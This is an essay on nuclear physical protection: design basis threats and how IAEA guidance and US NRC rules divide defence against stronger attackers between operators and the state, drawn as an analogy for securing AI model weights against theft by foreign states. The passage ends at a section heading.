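# Attacks beyond the operator's defences: how nuclear security divides duties with the state, and what that implies for protecting AI model weights

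## What operators must defend against, and what is left to the state

The companies and institutes that run nuclear power plants, fuel factories and research reactors must protect them with fences, alarms and guards against attackers up to a strength that the government sets. The main duty to defend against anything stronger falls to the government, which has police, intelligence services and an army. Private companies that develop artificial intelligence face a related problem. Foreign governments may want to steal their models, and someone has to decide how much of the defence the companies are responsible for. The nuclear arrangement is decades older than this problem, and governments have written it down in some detail.

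### Theft, sabotage and the people who guard against them

In the nuclear field, physical protection means measures that prevent, detect and defeat theft of nuclear material or sabotage of a nuclear site. Much of the common guidance on it comes from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), an intergovernmental body. The IAEA's *Physical Protection of Nuclear Material and Nuclear Facilities* (2018), a guide for governments, lists theft and sabotage as the two primary risks, which are different kinds of risk.

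Theft is a concern because stolen plutonium or enriched uranium could be used to build a nuclear explosive. Only two kilograms of plutonium that has not been in a reactor, or five kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, is enough to put material in Category I, which requires the strictest protection. A saboteur can instead damage the plant or the material where it stands, exposing workers or the public to radiation. A power reactor can therefore be a serious target for sabotage even if its fuel is of little use to a bomb-maker.

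Guards can lose control of the storeroom to thieves and still succeed if they keep the material from crossing the site boundary, a strategy the IAEA calls containment. But they have to stop saboteurs before the attack is complete, because the harm happens on site.

The operator, meaning the company or body licensed to run the site, designs the protection, sets it out in a security plan and keeps it working. A regulator approves the plan before any nuclear material enters the facility, inspects with and without notice, and can suspend or revoke the licence. (The IAEA calls it the "competent authority", and some countries have several.) The state, which backs both, makes the law, gathers intelligence on possible attackers and commands the police and armed forces. Countries differ over who employs the response force, the armed people who must stop an attack in progress. Where the operator does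 not employ them, the IAEA particularly insists that governments record who is responsible for what.

### The design basis threat

No guard force can stop every conceivable attacker, so an operator needs to know which ones it must stop. The design basis threat, or DBT, specifies them. The term comes from engineering, where a design basis is the set of conditions a structure must withstand, such as an earthquake of a given strength. The IAEA's *National Nuclear Security Threat Assessment, Design Basis Threats and Representative Threat Statements* (Nuclear Security Series No. 10-G, Rev. 1, 2021) describes a DBT as the "attributes and characteristics of potential insider and/or external adversaries" against which engineers design a site's protection and inspectors judge it. The state derives the DBT from a threat assessment, a wider study of who might attack and with what.

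States keep their DBTs confidential, since an attacker who knew the figures would know how much to bring. The IAEA does print a model, but as a form with the entries blank: "Insert a number", "Insert yes or no". With invented values, a completed form might describe the following attack:

> The attackers are six people willing to kill and to die. They have automatic rifles, twenty kilograms of explosive, power tools and one off-road vehicle. An employee has told them the layout of the site and the guards' shift times, but takes no part in the fighting. They have enough computer skill to forge an electronic entry pass.

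An operator with this DBT has to show that its walls, alarms and guards would defeat these six people under any credible plan their means allow. They might come through the gate with the forged pass, blow a hole in the fence, or split into two groups and use one as a diversion.

In a beyond-DBT attack, the attackers' capabilities exceed those the DBT describes. Twenty attackers would be beyond this DBT, as would six with an anti-tank missile, or six whose inside helper is an armed guard ready to shoot. Such an attack may still be plausible, since the IAEA expects states to leave out of the DBT some threats that their own assessments have identified. Defences built for six attackers might well hold against eight, but the operator does not have the prime responsibility for making sure that they do.

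Some sites have no DBT. For material of lower consequence, a regulator may instead prescribe specific measures, such as fences and locks, without telling the operator anything about the threat. As the IAEA explains in its guide on physical protection, the state then has the prime responsibility for addressing the risk, because it chose the measures, and the operator is responsible only for running and maintaining them properly. An operator that receives a DBT and designs its own defences is also responsible for whether those defences as a whole are good enough. The IAEA recommends that states base their requirements on a DBT for the most dangerous material and for plants where sabotage could have severe radiological consequences.

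### Above the line

Paragraphs 6.27 and 6.28 of the IAEA's threat guide set out who is responsible for attacks beyond the DBT. A threat assessment is likely to find a broad range of adversary capabilities. The state therefore has to set a level of capability above which responsibility for countering adversaries "will rest primarily with the State", because the operator's capabilities or resources "might be insufficient". DBTs describe adversaries below that level.

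The reasoning is practical. Some attackers are too strong for a company's guards, and the consequences of losing to them may be too great to leave to those guards. Money comes into it as well, for the IAEA tells states to balance cost, the effect on operations and other considerations when they choose the level. A power plant able to beat off a battalion would be an expensive way to make electricity and a hard place to work. (Choosing the level is a procedure of its own, in which officials screen possible adversaries and then adjust for policy.)

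The word "primarily" matters because the operator may still have to help the state protect the site against attacks above the line, or limit the harm once an attack has partly succeeded. If twenty attackers arrive at the invented plant, its guards can still raise the alarm, hold doors and tell the police which building matters most, while the control room shuts the reactor down. The state also keeps some of the risk below the line. It decides how well an operator's defences against theft must perform, usually by reference to the DBT, and it must accept the residual risk that those defences fail.

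Under paragraph 2.13 of the same guide, the state's contingency plan needs to consider the threats that the DBT excludes and coordinate the state's response with the operator's plan. On paper this leaves no gap, because the state is responsible for any threat outside the DBT.

A threat can easily be left with nobody prepared to meet it. Suppose intelligence officers report a group of twenty attackers with mortars. The government can raise the DBT and have the operator pay for a larger guard force and stronger buildings, or it can leave the DBT at six attackers and prepare a police or army unit that can reach the plant in time. If it leaves the DBT at six and prepares nothing, it is still formally responsible for defending against the larger group, but paragraphs 6.27 and 6.28 set no response time, force size or exercise that would reveal the failure.

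### What the treaty requires and what is only advice

Binding law on the subject is less detailed than the guidance. In July 2005, states amended the main treaty, the 1979 Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material, to cover nuclear facilities, and the amendment came into force in 2016. The Centre for International Law's *2005 Amendment to the Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material* (2005) gives the amended text, which includes twelve Fundamental Principles that each party must apply "insofar as is reasonable and practicable".

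Under Principle A, responsibility for establishing, implementing and maintaining a physical protection regime within a state "rests entirely with that State". Under Principle E, the state should ensure that the "prime responsibility" for implementing physical protection rests with the licence holders. The natural way to reconcile these principles is to read them as duties owed to different parties. The state answers to the other parties to the treaty for having a regime that works, and the licence holder answers to the state for its own site. On this reading, a government cannot discharge its duty by handing it to a company.

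Principle G also bases physical protection on the state's current evaluation of the threat, so the state decides how serious the threat is, even if an operator disagrees. Under Principle K, both licence holders and the authorities concerned should prepare and exercise contingency plans for theft and sabotage.

None of the twelve principles mentions a DBT, or a level of capability above which the state takes over. That threshold comes from the IAEA's guidance, which does not bind states. The threat guide that contains paragraphs 6.27 and 6.28 is an implementing guide, the third of the guidance's four tiers, below fundamentals and recommendations and above technical guidance. Lackner (2025) points out in *Recommendations for the ongoing revision of IAEA NSS No 13* that even the recommendations are not binding, although some national regulations and many bilateral agreements refer to them. She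 reports that many regulators say their countries follow the spirit of the recommendations but not necessarily every word.

Paragraphs 6.27 and 6.28 are still good evidence of how governments think the duty should be divided. Experts from member states help draft the guidance, a committee of member states approves it, and the IAEA uses "should" to mark an international consensus that a measure, or an equivalent one, is necessary. But the paragraphs give no one a legal claim against a government that neglects its share unless national law provides one.

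The treaty and guidance also focus mainly on non-state attackers. The IAEA's threat guide lists terrorists, other criminals and extremists as potential adversaries. The amended Convention leaves the actions of armed forces in an armed conflict to international humanitarian law. The IAEA's current recommendations date from 2011, and member states decided in 2024 to revise them. Some specialists think the focus on non-state attackers has become too narrow. *Modernizing IAEA Recommendations for a Changing Security Landscape* (2026), a paper from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, argues that planners must now consider dangers from states as well as from terrorist groups. It cites state-sponsored terrorism and wartime attacks on nuclear plants, but concedes that such dangers lie outside the IAEA's traditional remit.

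### Model weights

With AI models, foreign states become a leading concern. Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Training starts with more or less random numbers and adjusts them, over weeks or months on thousands of specialised chips, until the model produces useful output. The weights are stored as files. A trillion weights at two bytes each take up two terabytes, which fits on a drive small enough to hold in one hand. Anyone who copies the files and has enough chips can run the model.

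A stolen copy of the weights works as well as the original and loses value only as better models appear. The thief saves the whole cost of training and can train the model further for their own purposes. The developer can no longer watch for misuse, block accounts or withdraw the model, as it can on its own servers. With further training, the thief can often undo the safeguards that the developer trained into the weights.

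Stolen weights cannot be recovered in the way that stolen plutonium can. When thieves take plutonium, the owner's stock records show the loss, and police can look for the missing material. If they recover it, the thieves no longer have it. Locating and recovering stolen material is one of the four objectives that the IAEA sets for physical protection. Copying weights leaves the originals in place, so a developer may not notice the theft, and a developer that traces one stolen copy cannot know how many others exist. The means of mitigating the theft are also weak, so nearly all of the defence has to work before the files leave the developer's systems.

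A foreign intelligence service can work on one target for years, recruit a company's employees, tamper with equipment before delivery and use software flaws that no one else knows about. RAND, an American research institute, grades attackers on model weights on a five-level scale, from amateurs to the top operations of the most capable states. A company may be unable to defeat the strongest of these attackers alone, for much the same reason that a nuclear plant's guards cannot defeat an army. This raises the same question as paragraph 6.27: up to what level of attacker capability must the company defend itself, and who is responsible for defence above that level?

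The comparison with nuclear security is imperfect because foreign states are close to being the main threat to model weights. A nuclear regulator can leave foreign armies out of a DBT and still include terrorists, criminals and disloyal employees, so the operator has substantial duties whatever the state does about its share. For model weights, a rule that assigned defence against foreign states to the government would settle very little until the government also said what it would do.

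## How a state decides where the operator's duty ends

A government sets the limit of an operator's duty through a procedure that begins with intelligence reports and ends with a confidential document for the operator. The IAEA's threat guide divides the procedure into five tasks (paragraphs 6.9 to 6.24). Officials screen the possible attackers, collate their attributes, adjust the result for policy, tailor it to the site and finalise it. Little of this is specific to nuclear power, and a government could use the same procedure for the likely attackers of an AI developer.

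An invented country with one nuclear power plant can serve as an example. Its threat assessment describes four groups that might attack the plant:

| Group | Size | Means | Known aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protesters | 30 | Bolt cutters and ladders | Publicity |
| Terrorist cell | 5 | Automatic rifles, 20 kg of explosive, a van, an informant on the plant's staff | Mass casualties, at the cost of their own lives |
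| Robbery gang | 8 | Automatic rifles, explosive, power tools, two cars | Money |
| Insurgents from across the border | 20 | Automatic rifles, mortars, anti-tank missiles | Defeat of the country's army |

### Screening the attackers

Officials first list the targets where an attack could have unacceptable radiological consequences. The state itself defines what is unacceptable. They then ask which groups have the means to cause such an outcome. The protesters do not. Even if nobody stopped them on the way to the reactor, people with bolt cutters could not release a dangerous amount of radiation, so officials may drop them from the list. (The operator will still want to keep them out.)

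Officials may not drop a group from the DBT on the grounds that the plant's present defences would stop it. Suppose concrete blocks already stand across the approach road, and officials therefore leave out vehicle bombs. The operator would have no duty to defend against them. It could later remove the blocks to make room for lorries, exposing the plant without breaking any rule. The IAEA gives this kind of removal as the reason for the restriction, which it describes as deliberately conservative.

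Officials next assess motive. They may exclude a group that has neither the motivation nor the intention to cause such harm, but the IAEA urges caution when the group is highly capable. They should ask how good their evidence about its motives is, and whether its aims fit the likely consequences of an attack.

The robbers want money, and although nobody will buy reactor fuel from them, they could seize the plant and demand a ransom. The IAEA's *Development, Use and Maintenance of the Design Basis Threat* (2009), the forerunner of the present guide, listed taking control of a facility for blackmail as a possible malicious act. Officials therefore keep the robbers on the list. They also keep the insurgents, who have so far attacked only army posts, because the evidence about their plans comes from a handful of intercepted messages. A lack of motive is less reassuring than a lack of means, because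 a group can change its aims in a week but needs much longer to acquire mortars and trained crews.

Officials have to document why they excluded a group, and reconsider it if new information undermines those reasons.

### Describing and adjusting the attacker

In the second task, officials sort the remaining groups into types, such as terrorists or criminals, and describe each type. The IAEA asks for a combination of features that could realistically occur together. Adding up the worst features of all three groups would instead produce twenty suicidal attackers with mortars and an informant inside the plant, and no such group appears in the threat assessment. Officials add the robbers' power tools to the description of the terrorist cell because the terrorists could buy such tools in a shop. They leave out the mortars because the cell has no known way of getting them.

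The third task, adjusting for policy, can move the line in either direction. Conservatism raises it. Intelligence may be wrong, the threat may grow during the life of the defences, and some attackers may be unknown to the intelligence services. In the example, the estimate of five terrorists rests on a single informer, so officials raise the number to eight. The robbery gang, which also has eight members, now falls within what the operator must defend against. (For a new plant, the IAEA points out that designing for a stronger attacker at the outset may be cheaper than adding defences later.)

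Cost-benefit analysis can lower the line again. Officials weigh the plant's value to society, the damage from a successful attack and the cost of preventing one. They also compare that cost with the cost of protecting other dangerous sites, such as chemical works. Suppose defences against eight attackers cost €12 million a year and defences against six cost €7 million. The ministry believes the €5 million difference would save more lives at a chlorine factory, so it sets the number at six, which puts the gang above the line.

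The government also decides that fighting mortar crews is the army's job, so defending against the insurgents remains outside the operator's duty whether the number is six or eight.

In the fourth task, officials tailor the description to the site. Open farmland surrounds this plant, so they replace the terrorists' van with an off-road vehicle. The gates use electronic passes, so they assume the attackers have enough computer skill to forge one. For a shipment of nuclear material, they would consider the route and the type of transport.

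Finally, officials invite comments from other authorities and affected parties, which would include the operator. The authority the state has put in charge makes the final decision, and the operator receives a DBT of six attackers. That decision can change later, since the IAEA suggests that officials might review the threat assessment and the DBT every 12 to 18 months.

### The political choice inside the procedure

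Paragraph 6.20 includes "the division of nuclear security responsibilities between the State and operators" among the policy factors in the third task. This makes the procedure partly circular, because the DBT defines where the operator's duty ends, but officials need some idea of where it should end before they can write the DBT. Paragraphs 6.27 and 6.28 require a threshold, but the five tasks don't include a separate step for choosing it.

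The circularity is harmless as long as everyone understands that the government has made a choice. Intelligence officers can tell a ministry that twenty insurgents have mortars, but not whether a power company or the army should pay to stop them. The ministry has to decide that on other grounds, such as what weapons guards may lawfully carry, what the company can afford and how near the closest barracks is. The IAEA wrote in its 2009 guide that the operator's share should accord with its "missions, capabilities, resources, and authority", and that a DBT was not intended as a statement about actual threats.

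An operator cannot tell from a DBT alone how much danger exists. A DBT of six attackers might mean that intelligence officers know of no larger group, or that they know of several and the government has made the army responsible for defending against them.

The IAEA also wants regulators to consider what operators know about the costs and safety effects of security measures, and accepts that this knowledge might affect how responsibility is divided. That is sensible, because a regulator who ignored such advice could order defences that made the plant harder to run safely. But it gives operators a say in the size of their own duty, which they have a financial interest in keeping small. Lowering the number from eight to six removes the robbery gang just as screening would have, yet the paragraphs on policy adjustment do not repeat the instruction to document why a group has dropped out.

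Paragraph 6.21 is also doubtful on this point. There the IAEA says that conservatism and the other policy factors are likely to raise the attacker's assumed capabilities, while cost-benefit considerations might lower them. The division of duties is one of those other factors, and a government that takes more of the work on itself has a reason to ask less of the operator. (American regulators use a standard of their own for this choice, which turns on what a private guard force can reasonably do.)

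### Bunn's case for a stronger DBT

Matthew Bunn, a nuclear security researcher at Harvard, would give governments much less freedom to weaken the DBT. He made one version of the argument in *All Stocks of Weapons-Usable Nuclear Materials Worldwide Must be Protected*, written with E.P. Maslin, a retired general who had been in charge of security for Russia's nuclear weapons. The paper proposes that a DBT for nuclear weapons, plutonium or highly enriched uranium include the capabilities that terrorists and criminals have shown they can bring together in the country concerned, plus any others that its intelligence agencies think most likely. It says the DBT should also include the capabilities that international terrorists might be able to bring to any country.

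The second test sets the same minimum threat for every country. The attackers are a modest, well-trained group that can operate as more than one team, and they might have rocket-propelled grenades as well as automatic weapons and explosives. They may carry forged papers, wear military uniforms, bring bombs on their bodies or in a van, and use unusual vehicles or routes. A well-placed insider may help them or steal the material alone. Bunn and Maslin include the insider because insiders committed or assisted every theft of such material whose origin is documented. They add that even a trustworthy employee can be coerced. In Northern Ireland, a gang kidnapped the families of two senior bank officers, and the officers then opened the vault.

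The argument for a common minimum is that attackers can travel. Terrorists who want a bomb can steal the material from the weakest site they can find in any country, not just the one they mean to attack. Bunn, Roth and Tobey, in *Protecting Nuclear Materials and Facilities Against the Full Spectrum of Plausible Threats*, give the example of a robbery in Sweden, which few people would call a high-threat country. In 2009, a gang, much of it from Serbia, landed a helicopter on the roof of a cash depot in Västberga. Armed with automatic weapons, they broke in through a ceiling window and blew open the vault. They had scattered metal spikes on the surrounding roads to delay police cars and left a fake bomb at the police heliport.

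The robbery is good evidence of what thieves can organise in a quiet country, but weaker evidence about saboteurs, who have different aims and do not need to get away. Bunn and colleagues also warn against treating past attacks as an upper limit, because attackers may have brought only as many people as they thought they needed. They report that nuclear security experts in several countries nonetheless dismiss some methods as implausible, even though thieves have already used them at other kinds of site.

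Bunn and colleagues address the concern that attackers would learn what to prepare for from a published minimum. They reply that states would describe the minimum only in general terms and that many would exceed it, since defences adequate in Canada might fall far short in Pakistan. Attackers with an insider's help would already know much more about a site than they could learn from the published minimum.

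Cost is a harder objection. Bunn and Maslin accept that governments must balance cost against the threat, and that people will disagree about how. A poor country might adopt the common minimum on paper and then fail to pay for it. One answer is to remove the material, as the US Department of Energy did in many countries through its Global Threat Reduction Initiative. That can work for a research reactor with a small stock of highly enriched uranium, but a country cannot so easily give up a power plant that supplies its electricity.

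There is also a limit to what operators can do. Bunn and colleagues want states to make operators defend against the full range of capabilities that security agencies judge plausible, for bomb material and for sites where sabotage would have severe consequences. In the invented country, that would put the robbery gang back in the DBT. Taken literally, it would also put back the insurgents, who are far beyond what a company's guards could handle. The argument is most persuasive as a standard for the combined defences of the operator and the state. Bunn and colleagues recognise that some countries divide the work, and ask each organisation to prove it can do its part.

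### Criticisms of the DBT method

Bunn accepts the DBT as a method but argues about its level, while other critics object to the method itself. Kirkham and Kuperman (2013) set out the main criticisms in *Protecting U.S. Nuclear Facilities from Terrorist Attack*, a University of Texas working paper, and examined the proposed alternatives just as sceptically.

The first criticism is that a DBT describes a fixed enemy, while real attackers adapt. If an operator strengthens its gates, they may come by water or choose a different target. Some critics would therefore replace the DBT with game theory, the mathematical study of choices that depend on what others will do. In their models, an attacker picks the target with the highest expected payoff, which depends on the chance of success, the damage done and how much the attacker values that damage. The defender spends money to make the attacker's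 best option as poor as possible. Once a plant is defended well enough that attackers would prefer another target, additional money should go to protecting that other target, even if a successful attack on the plant would do more harm.

Kirkham and Kuperman reply that governments cannot measure these payoffs, least of all how much a particular terrorist values a particular kind of damage. The models also typically assume that attackers know the defences perfectly. When al-Qaeda planned the attacks of September 2001, it considered crashing an airliner into a nuclear plant but rejected the idea because it wrongly believed that the airspace was restricted and that the aircraft would be shot down. A model that assumed perfect information would not have predicted that decision.

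The reply is a strong argument against replacing the DBT with a formula. But the criticism still exposes a weakness in the third task, where officials compare the cost of protecting different sites but do not have to consider where attackers will go once one site is better protected.

A second criticism is that security planners concentrate on the most severe attack and neglect less severe ones that are more likely. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission adopted its first DBT in the 1970s, by analogy with the "design basis accident" that a reactor must withstand. Early work on reactor safety also concentrated on the worst credible accident, until engineers began estimating how often each kind of accident would happen. It is harder to estimate how often attacks will happen than how often pumps will fail, because there have been few attacks on nuclear sites to count and attackers choose when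 to strike. Kirkham and Kuperman cite the long history of surprise attacks as evidence that intelligence agencies cannot reliably predict which sites are in danger.

Sergiy Kondratov and Friedrich Steinhausler, whom Kirkham and Kuperman quote, complain that a threat assessment can become "a compromise between a real threat perception and economic abilities". They would make the compromise explicit by setting three levels of design basis threat. The highest would cover the maximum credible non-state attacker, the middle one would be the most that a country could afford, and an international body would set the lowest. Governments would pay where private companies could not. Kirkham and Kuperman object that an act of nuclear terrorism could affect the whole world, so other countries have little reason to accept the lower levels. If the tiers were public, attackers could also use them to find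 the weakest sites.

Kirkham and Kuperman mainly object to inconsistency. Three American agencies set design basis threats (DBTs), and the same kind of bomb material can have weaker protection at a private site than at a government one. They recommend a single DBT for every American site where an attack could be catastrophic, because they think the government knows too little about terrorists' preferences, or about the relative consequences of different attacks, to justify such large differences. A defender of the present practice could answer that sites differ, which is why the IAEA has a tailoring task. Kirkham and Kuperman accept that a weaker DBT for private companies would make sense if government forces supplied the rest of the defence.

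### Attackers that no force has orders to stop

Kirkham and Kuperman describe two dangerous mistakes people make about privately run American sites. One is to believe that the design basis threat (DBT) already covers the strongest credible non-state attacker. The other is to believe that the government already provides whatever extra protection that attacker would require. They say government forces often do not supply this protection.

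The five tasks make the second mistake easy because they end with a document for the operator, and none of them has officials write a matching one for the police or the army. The IAEA tells governments to involve or consult these forces while developing a DBT, so they should at least know which attackers it omits. But a police chief who knows about the robbery gang may still lack the people, vehicles or orders to defend a nuclear plant against it.

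A threat just above the line can be quite likely and still be nobody's responsibility in practice. In the invented country, this may make the gang a worse problem than the insurgents. The army already fights the insurgents and expects to continue. The ministry put the gang above the line only to save €5 million a year, so the operator no longer has to plan for it, and the police think of it as a danger to banks.

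It is hard to tell from public evidence how common such gaps are. Bunn and colleagues write that American operators undergo inspections and mock attacks, but that the state's ability to handle attacks beyond the DBT is "rarely if ever" tested. They cite no source for this, and a government might keep such exercises secret. Kirkham and Kuperman relied on public documents and testimony from campaign groups, because the details of the DBT are classified. The two judgements are also not fully independent, since Bunn commented on a draft of their paper. They are still a reason to ask governments for proof. A government could start by confirming that it holds such exercises, without publishing the results.

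As a remedy, Kirkham and Kuperman propose splitting the DBT. The government would write one description of the maximum credible non-state attacker, then require the operator to defend against a smaller threat within it and government forces to defend against the larger one. The IAEA's 2009 guide used the term similarly, to cover the attackers that operators and state organisations had to counter between them. The 2021 guide limits it to attackers below the threshold. In the invented country, a split DBT would still list the robbery gang and the insurgents, and would name a police or army unit to defend against each.

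If a state named an army unit to help defend a plant, someone with authority over the army, such as a cabinet minister, would still have to check that the unit had enough people and had practised reaching the plant. A regulator can suspend an operator's licence, but it has no comparable power over an army.

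## The American rule on foreign enemies and private guards

American regulators excused operators from defending against foreign enemies ten years before adopting a DBT. Under a 1967 regulation, *Attacks and destructive acts by enemies of the United States* (10 CFR 50.13), a company that applies to build and run a reactor need not provide design features or other measures "for the specific purpose" of protecting it against "attacks and destructive acts, including sabotage", by an enemy of the United States, whether "a foreign government or other person".

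The 1967 regulation limits the operator's duty according to who the attacker is. In 2007 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which regulates civil nuclear sites in the United States, adopted a DBT rule that limits this duty according to what private guards can do. Both apply to the same power plants, but they exclude different sets of attackers.

### A reactor within reach of Cuba

Early in 1966 the Florida Power & Light Company applied to build two reactors at Turkey Point, about 25 miles south of Miami. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the NRC's predecessor, scheduled a hearing on the application. Paul Siegel, a Miami resident who represented himself, asked to take part because he feared a bombing attack from Cuba. He argued that the AEC should consider the years 1970 to 2011, when the reactors would be running, and not only conditions in 1967.

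The AEC told its hearing board not to consider the subject. It had approved a draft of the regulation on 9 February 1967, the day before the parties argued about whether Siegel could take part, and it adopted the final version that September. The Congressional Research Service (2008) traces the regulation to the fear that Cuba might attack reactors in Florida, but the AEC presented it as writing down what it had always done.

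Siegel took the AEC to court. *Siegel v. Atomic Energy Commission* (McGowan, 1968) gives the AEC's three reasons for its policy. First, a civilian company could not realistically predict how an enemy would attack and design defences to match. Second, Americans had always relied on the military for this kind of protection, and every citizen shared the burden of it. Third, much of the relevant information was secret, and it would be unwise to discuss the rest in a public hearing. The AEC added that a reactor's massive containment and rapid shutdown systems, though designed for accidents, might also help in an enemy attack.

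Siegel lost. McGowan wrote that Congress had left the AEC unusually free to decide how to regulate. When Congress required reactors to be consistent with "the common defense and security", it was thinking of the military's need for nuclear material, of theft and of disloyal employees or owners. By "health and safety" it meant industrial accidents. An applicant therefore had to show that its plant was safe from "his own treachery, negligence, or incapacity", but did not have to show that it was safe from whatever a foreign enemy might be able to send against it in 1984. The AEC had in effect decided that a heavier burden would end civilian nuclear power, and McGowan thought Congress had given it the authority to decide this.

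The judges decided only that the AEC could leave enemy attack out of licensing. They made no finding about what air defences protected Turkey Point, and the AEC did not need one to win.

Two of the AEC's reasons became much weaker once the United States had a DBT. A DBT is a way of predicting attacks well enough to design defences against them, and because its details are confidential, officials can use secret intelligence without discussing it in public. The military's role and the power of modern weapons are still good reasons not to ask an electricity company to defend against bombers, but they don't do much to justify exempting it from defending against foreign sabotage, because a foreign agent carrying explosives through the fence calls for much the same defences as a domestic saboteur.

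### Enemies of the state and attackers beyond the DBT

The nuclear industry cited the 1967 regulation to oppose later security requirements. The NRC's first DBT, adopted in 1977, described saboteurs with hand-held weapons and perhaps some inside information. In 1994, after an intruder entered a nuclear plant and terrorists bombed the World Trade Center with a van, the NRC added vehicle bombs to the DBT and ordered plants to install vehicle barriers. Industry representatives objected that the 1967 regulation, 10 CFR 50.13, excused them. The NRC replied that building a vehicle barrier was far more practical than defending against a missile, and that the regulation excused companies only from work that belonged to the armed forces.

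After the attacks of September 2001, the NRC strengthened the DBT again through confidential orders to operators in April 2003. Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, and San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace, a Californian nuclear safety group, sued. According to Public Citizen, the NRC had unlawfully changed the DBT without a public rulemaking, and the suit became moot when the NRC agreed to hold one. In 2005 Congress ordered the NRC to revise the DBT and to consider twelve factors, including large coordinated teams of attackers, help from several employees, and modern weaponry.

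The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Design Basis Threat* (2007) covers power reactors and the fuel factories that hold the most dangerous material. The published text describes well-trained attackers who are willing to kill or be killed. They have automatic weapons, explosives and help from inside the plant, and they can arrive by land or water, in one group or several. They may also use a vehicle bomb in the assault. The number of attackers, the exact weapons and the size of the bomb are in confidential documents.

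Several people who commented on the draft asked how these attackers differed from the enemies of the state in the 1967 regulation. Why, some wanted to know, was an organisation like al-Qaeda not an enemy of the United States? The NRC answered that the DBT "does not focus on the identity, sponsorship, or nationality" of attackers. Being beyond the DBT and being an enemy of the state were different things. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the confidential number of attackers were six:

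| Attackers | Enemy of the United States? | Within the DBT? |
|---|---|---|
| Six foreign agents with rifles | Yes | Yes |
| A foreign army unit with missiles | Yes | No |
| Six American extremists with rifles | No | Yes |
| Thirty American extremists with rifles | No | No |

The operator must be able to defeat six people with rifles, yet the 1967 regulation excuses it from protecting against foreign sabotage, which seems to create a conflict if the six are foreign agents. The regulation's words "for the specific purpose" allow both rules to hold. An operator does not have to build anything extra just because an attacker might come from a foreign government, but the guards and walls it already needs for other attackers will serve against foreign agents too.

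The NRC had a practical reason for keeping the two ideas separate. Industry representatives argued that the DBT already described the strongest attackers that private guards could be asked to stop, so any increase would conflict with the 1967 regulation. If the NRC had accepted this, it could hardly have raised the DBT again. The NRC replied that threats change, and that guards might acquire better means of defence.

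Capability is also the better test for guards, because they cannot tell who is paying the attackers. To use this test, the NRC had to read the 1967 regulation narrowly. It described the regulation as mainly concerned with attacks that typically only a foreign military could carry out, although the text includes sabotage and is not limited to governments.

### What a private guard force can reasonably do

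The NRC based the DBT on the attackers "against which a private security force can reasonably be expected to defend". In *Public Citizen v. NRC* (Hall and Thomas, 2009), a federal appeals court reviewed the 2007 rule. Judge Hall, writing for the majority, found that two considerations ran through the history of the American DBT: whether a threat was credible, and whether private guards could reasonably be expected to engage it. The DBT therefore leaves out threats that are credible but too strong for the guards. If terrorists acquired anti-tank missiles, the danger to a plant could grow greatly while its DBT stayed the same.

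The NRC's most concrete ground for the standard is weapons law. Nuclear guards could generally have only the weapons available to civilians. Congress had just given the NRC power to authorise heavier ones, but the most powerful would stay with the police and the military. If guards could meet a DBT only with weapons they were not allowed to have, meeting it would mean breaking the law, and the NRC was right to call such a requirement unreasonable. The NRC left attacks from the air out of the DBT partly because active defence against them would require military weapons.

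But Congress can change this limit, as it did in 2005. The NRC can look to weapons law for what guards can do now, but the government has to decide on other grounds whether they should be able to do more.

It also doesn't settle how many attackers guards should face. Guards can carry the same weapons as thirty attackers with rifles, and a company could hire sixty such guards to stop them. Any reason for leaving a group like this out of the DBT must therefore be something other than the limits on guards' weapons.

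The NRC described how it arrived at its confidential number. Its staff analysed the size of the groups in hundreds of terrorist attacks, including a few unusually large ones, and looked separately at attacks on protected sites and at terrorists' training manuals. Law enforcement and intelligence agencies took part. This is a sensible way to estimate what attackers might bring, although Bunn and colleagues warn that future attackers may bring more. But it does not measure what guards can do, so if the number really came from such an analysis, the private security force standard did little to determine it.

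Some commenters wanted the DBT to include at least 19 attackers, the number of hijackers in September 2001. The NRC replied that one official report had described the attacks as four coordinated hijackings, while the FBI had counted them as a single act by four teams. How officials classify the hijackings is a poor guide to how many people might attack a power plant. A better reply would have been that 19 has no special significance, and that a serious case for a larger number would have to start from how many attackers a group can recruit, train and hide.

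Cyber attack fits the standard least well. The 2007 rule made it an explicit part of the DBT. The NRC defined it as the ability to exploit weaknesses in a site's computers to alter or destroy data, block access or stop equipment from working. The definition does not include copying data. A company needs no special permit to install a firewall, so weapons law can't be used to decide where its duty should end. The NRC pointed out that operators already had cyber security programmes under its earlier orders, which is evidence that they could take on the task but not of how strong an attacker they could stop.

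### A shared defence without a boundary

The NRC's other main reason was that responsibility for defending important industrial sites is shared. It named the Departments of Defense and Homeland Security, federal and state police, and other agencies, and wrote that anyone setting a DBT had to make "certain assumptions" about what they would contribute.

A regulator has good reason to make assumptions about the police and the army, since ignoring them would mean asking companies to duplicate them. But the 2007 rule requires nothing that would make those assumptions true. Two commenters warned that in some large cities, traffic and communications problems would prevent outside help from arriving in time. The NRC replied that the capabilities of outside responders were beyond the scope of the rule. It described a separate programme in which the Department of Homeland Security led reviews of each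 site's defences and the local emergency services, and reported that these reviews had already produced low-cost improvements. Such reviews can find a slow police response, which a company may still depend on even if it complies fully with the DBT.

Several commenters asked for a clear boundary between the company's duties and the government's. The NRC called this "neither possible nor desirable". It preferred that companies and government bodies combine their efforts, so that a site would have all available help against as many kinds of attack as possible. It relied on plans agreed in advance with local police, and on a duty to report attacks promptly so that federal agencies could respond.

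The NRC's objection to a boundary is sound as an objection to rigid orders during an attack. Nobody wants a police commander to hold back because there are only five attackers, or a guard to stop fighting because there are seven. But someone has to pay for armoured vehicles and training before an attack. A boundary for that purpose would define what each body has to prepare for, and need not stop anyone from helping.

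The rule describes the largest threats against which companies "must be able to defend with high assurance", and the confidential documents supply the details. An operator can use them to work out how much it has to do, but the rule contains nothing equivalent for a police chief.

The NRC expected that guards facing a stronger force than they were legally required to defend against would keep fighting, "with a graded reduction in effectiveness". It was confident that they would respond to a threat of any size.

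Guards would probably fight a group larger than the DBT, and the defences built for the DBT would still be in place, but their effectiveness might not fall gradually. Suppose a plant's guards can cover four approaches to the control room. Attackers who come by four routes meet resistance on each, but a group with enough people for a fifth may get in unopposed. A small increase in numbers would then turn a successful defence into a complete failure. The NRC tests guards with force-on-force exercises, in which a trained team stages a mock attack, but it designs these exercises around the DBT, so success in them is not evidence of how guards would perform against stronger attackers.

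### The case against federal guards

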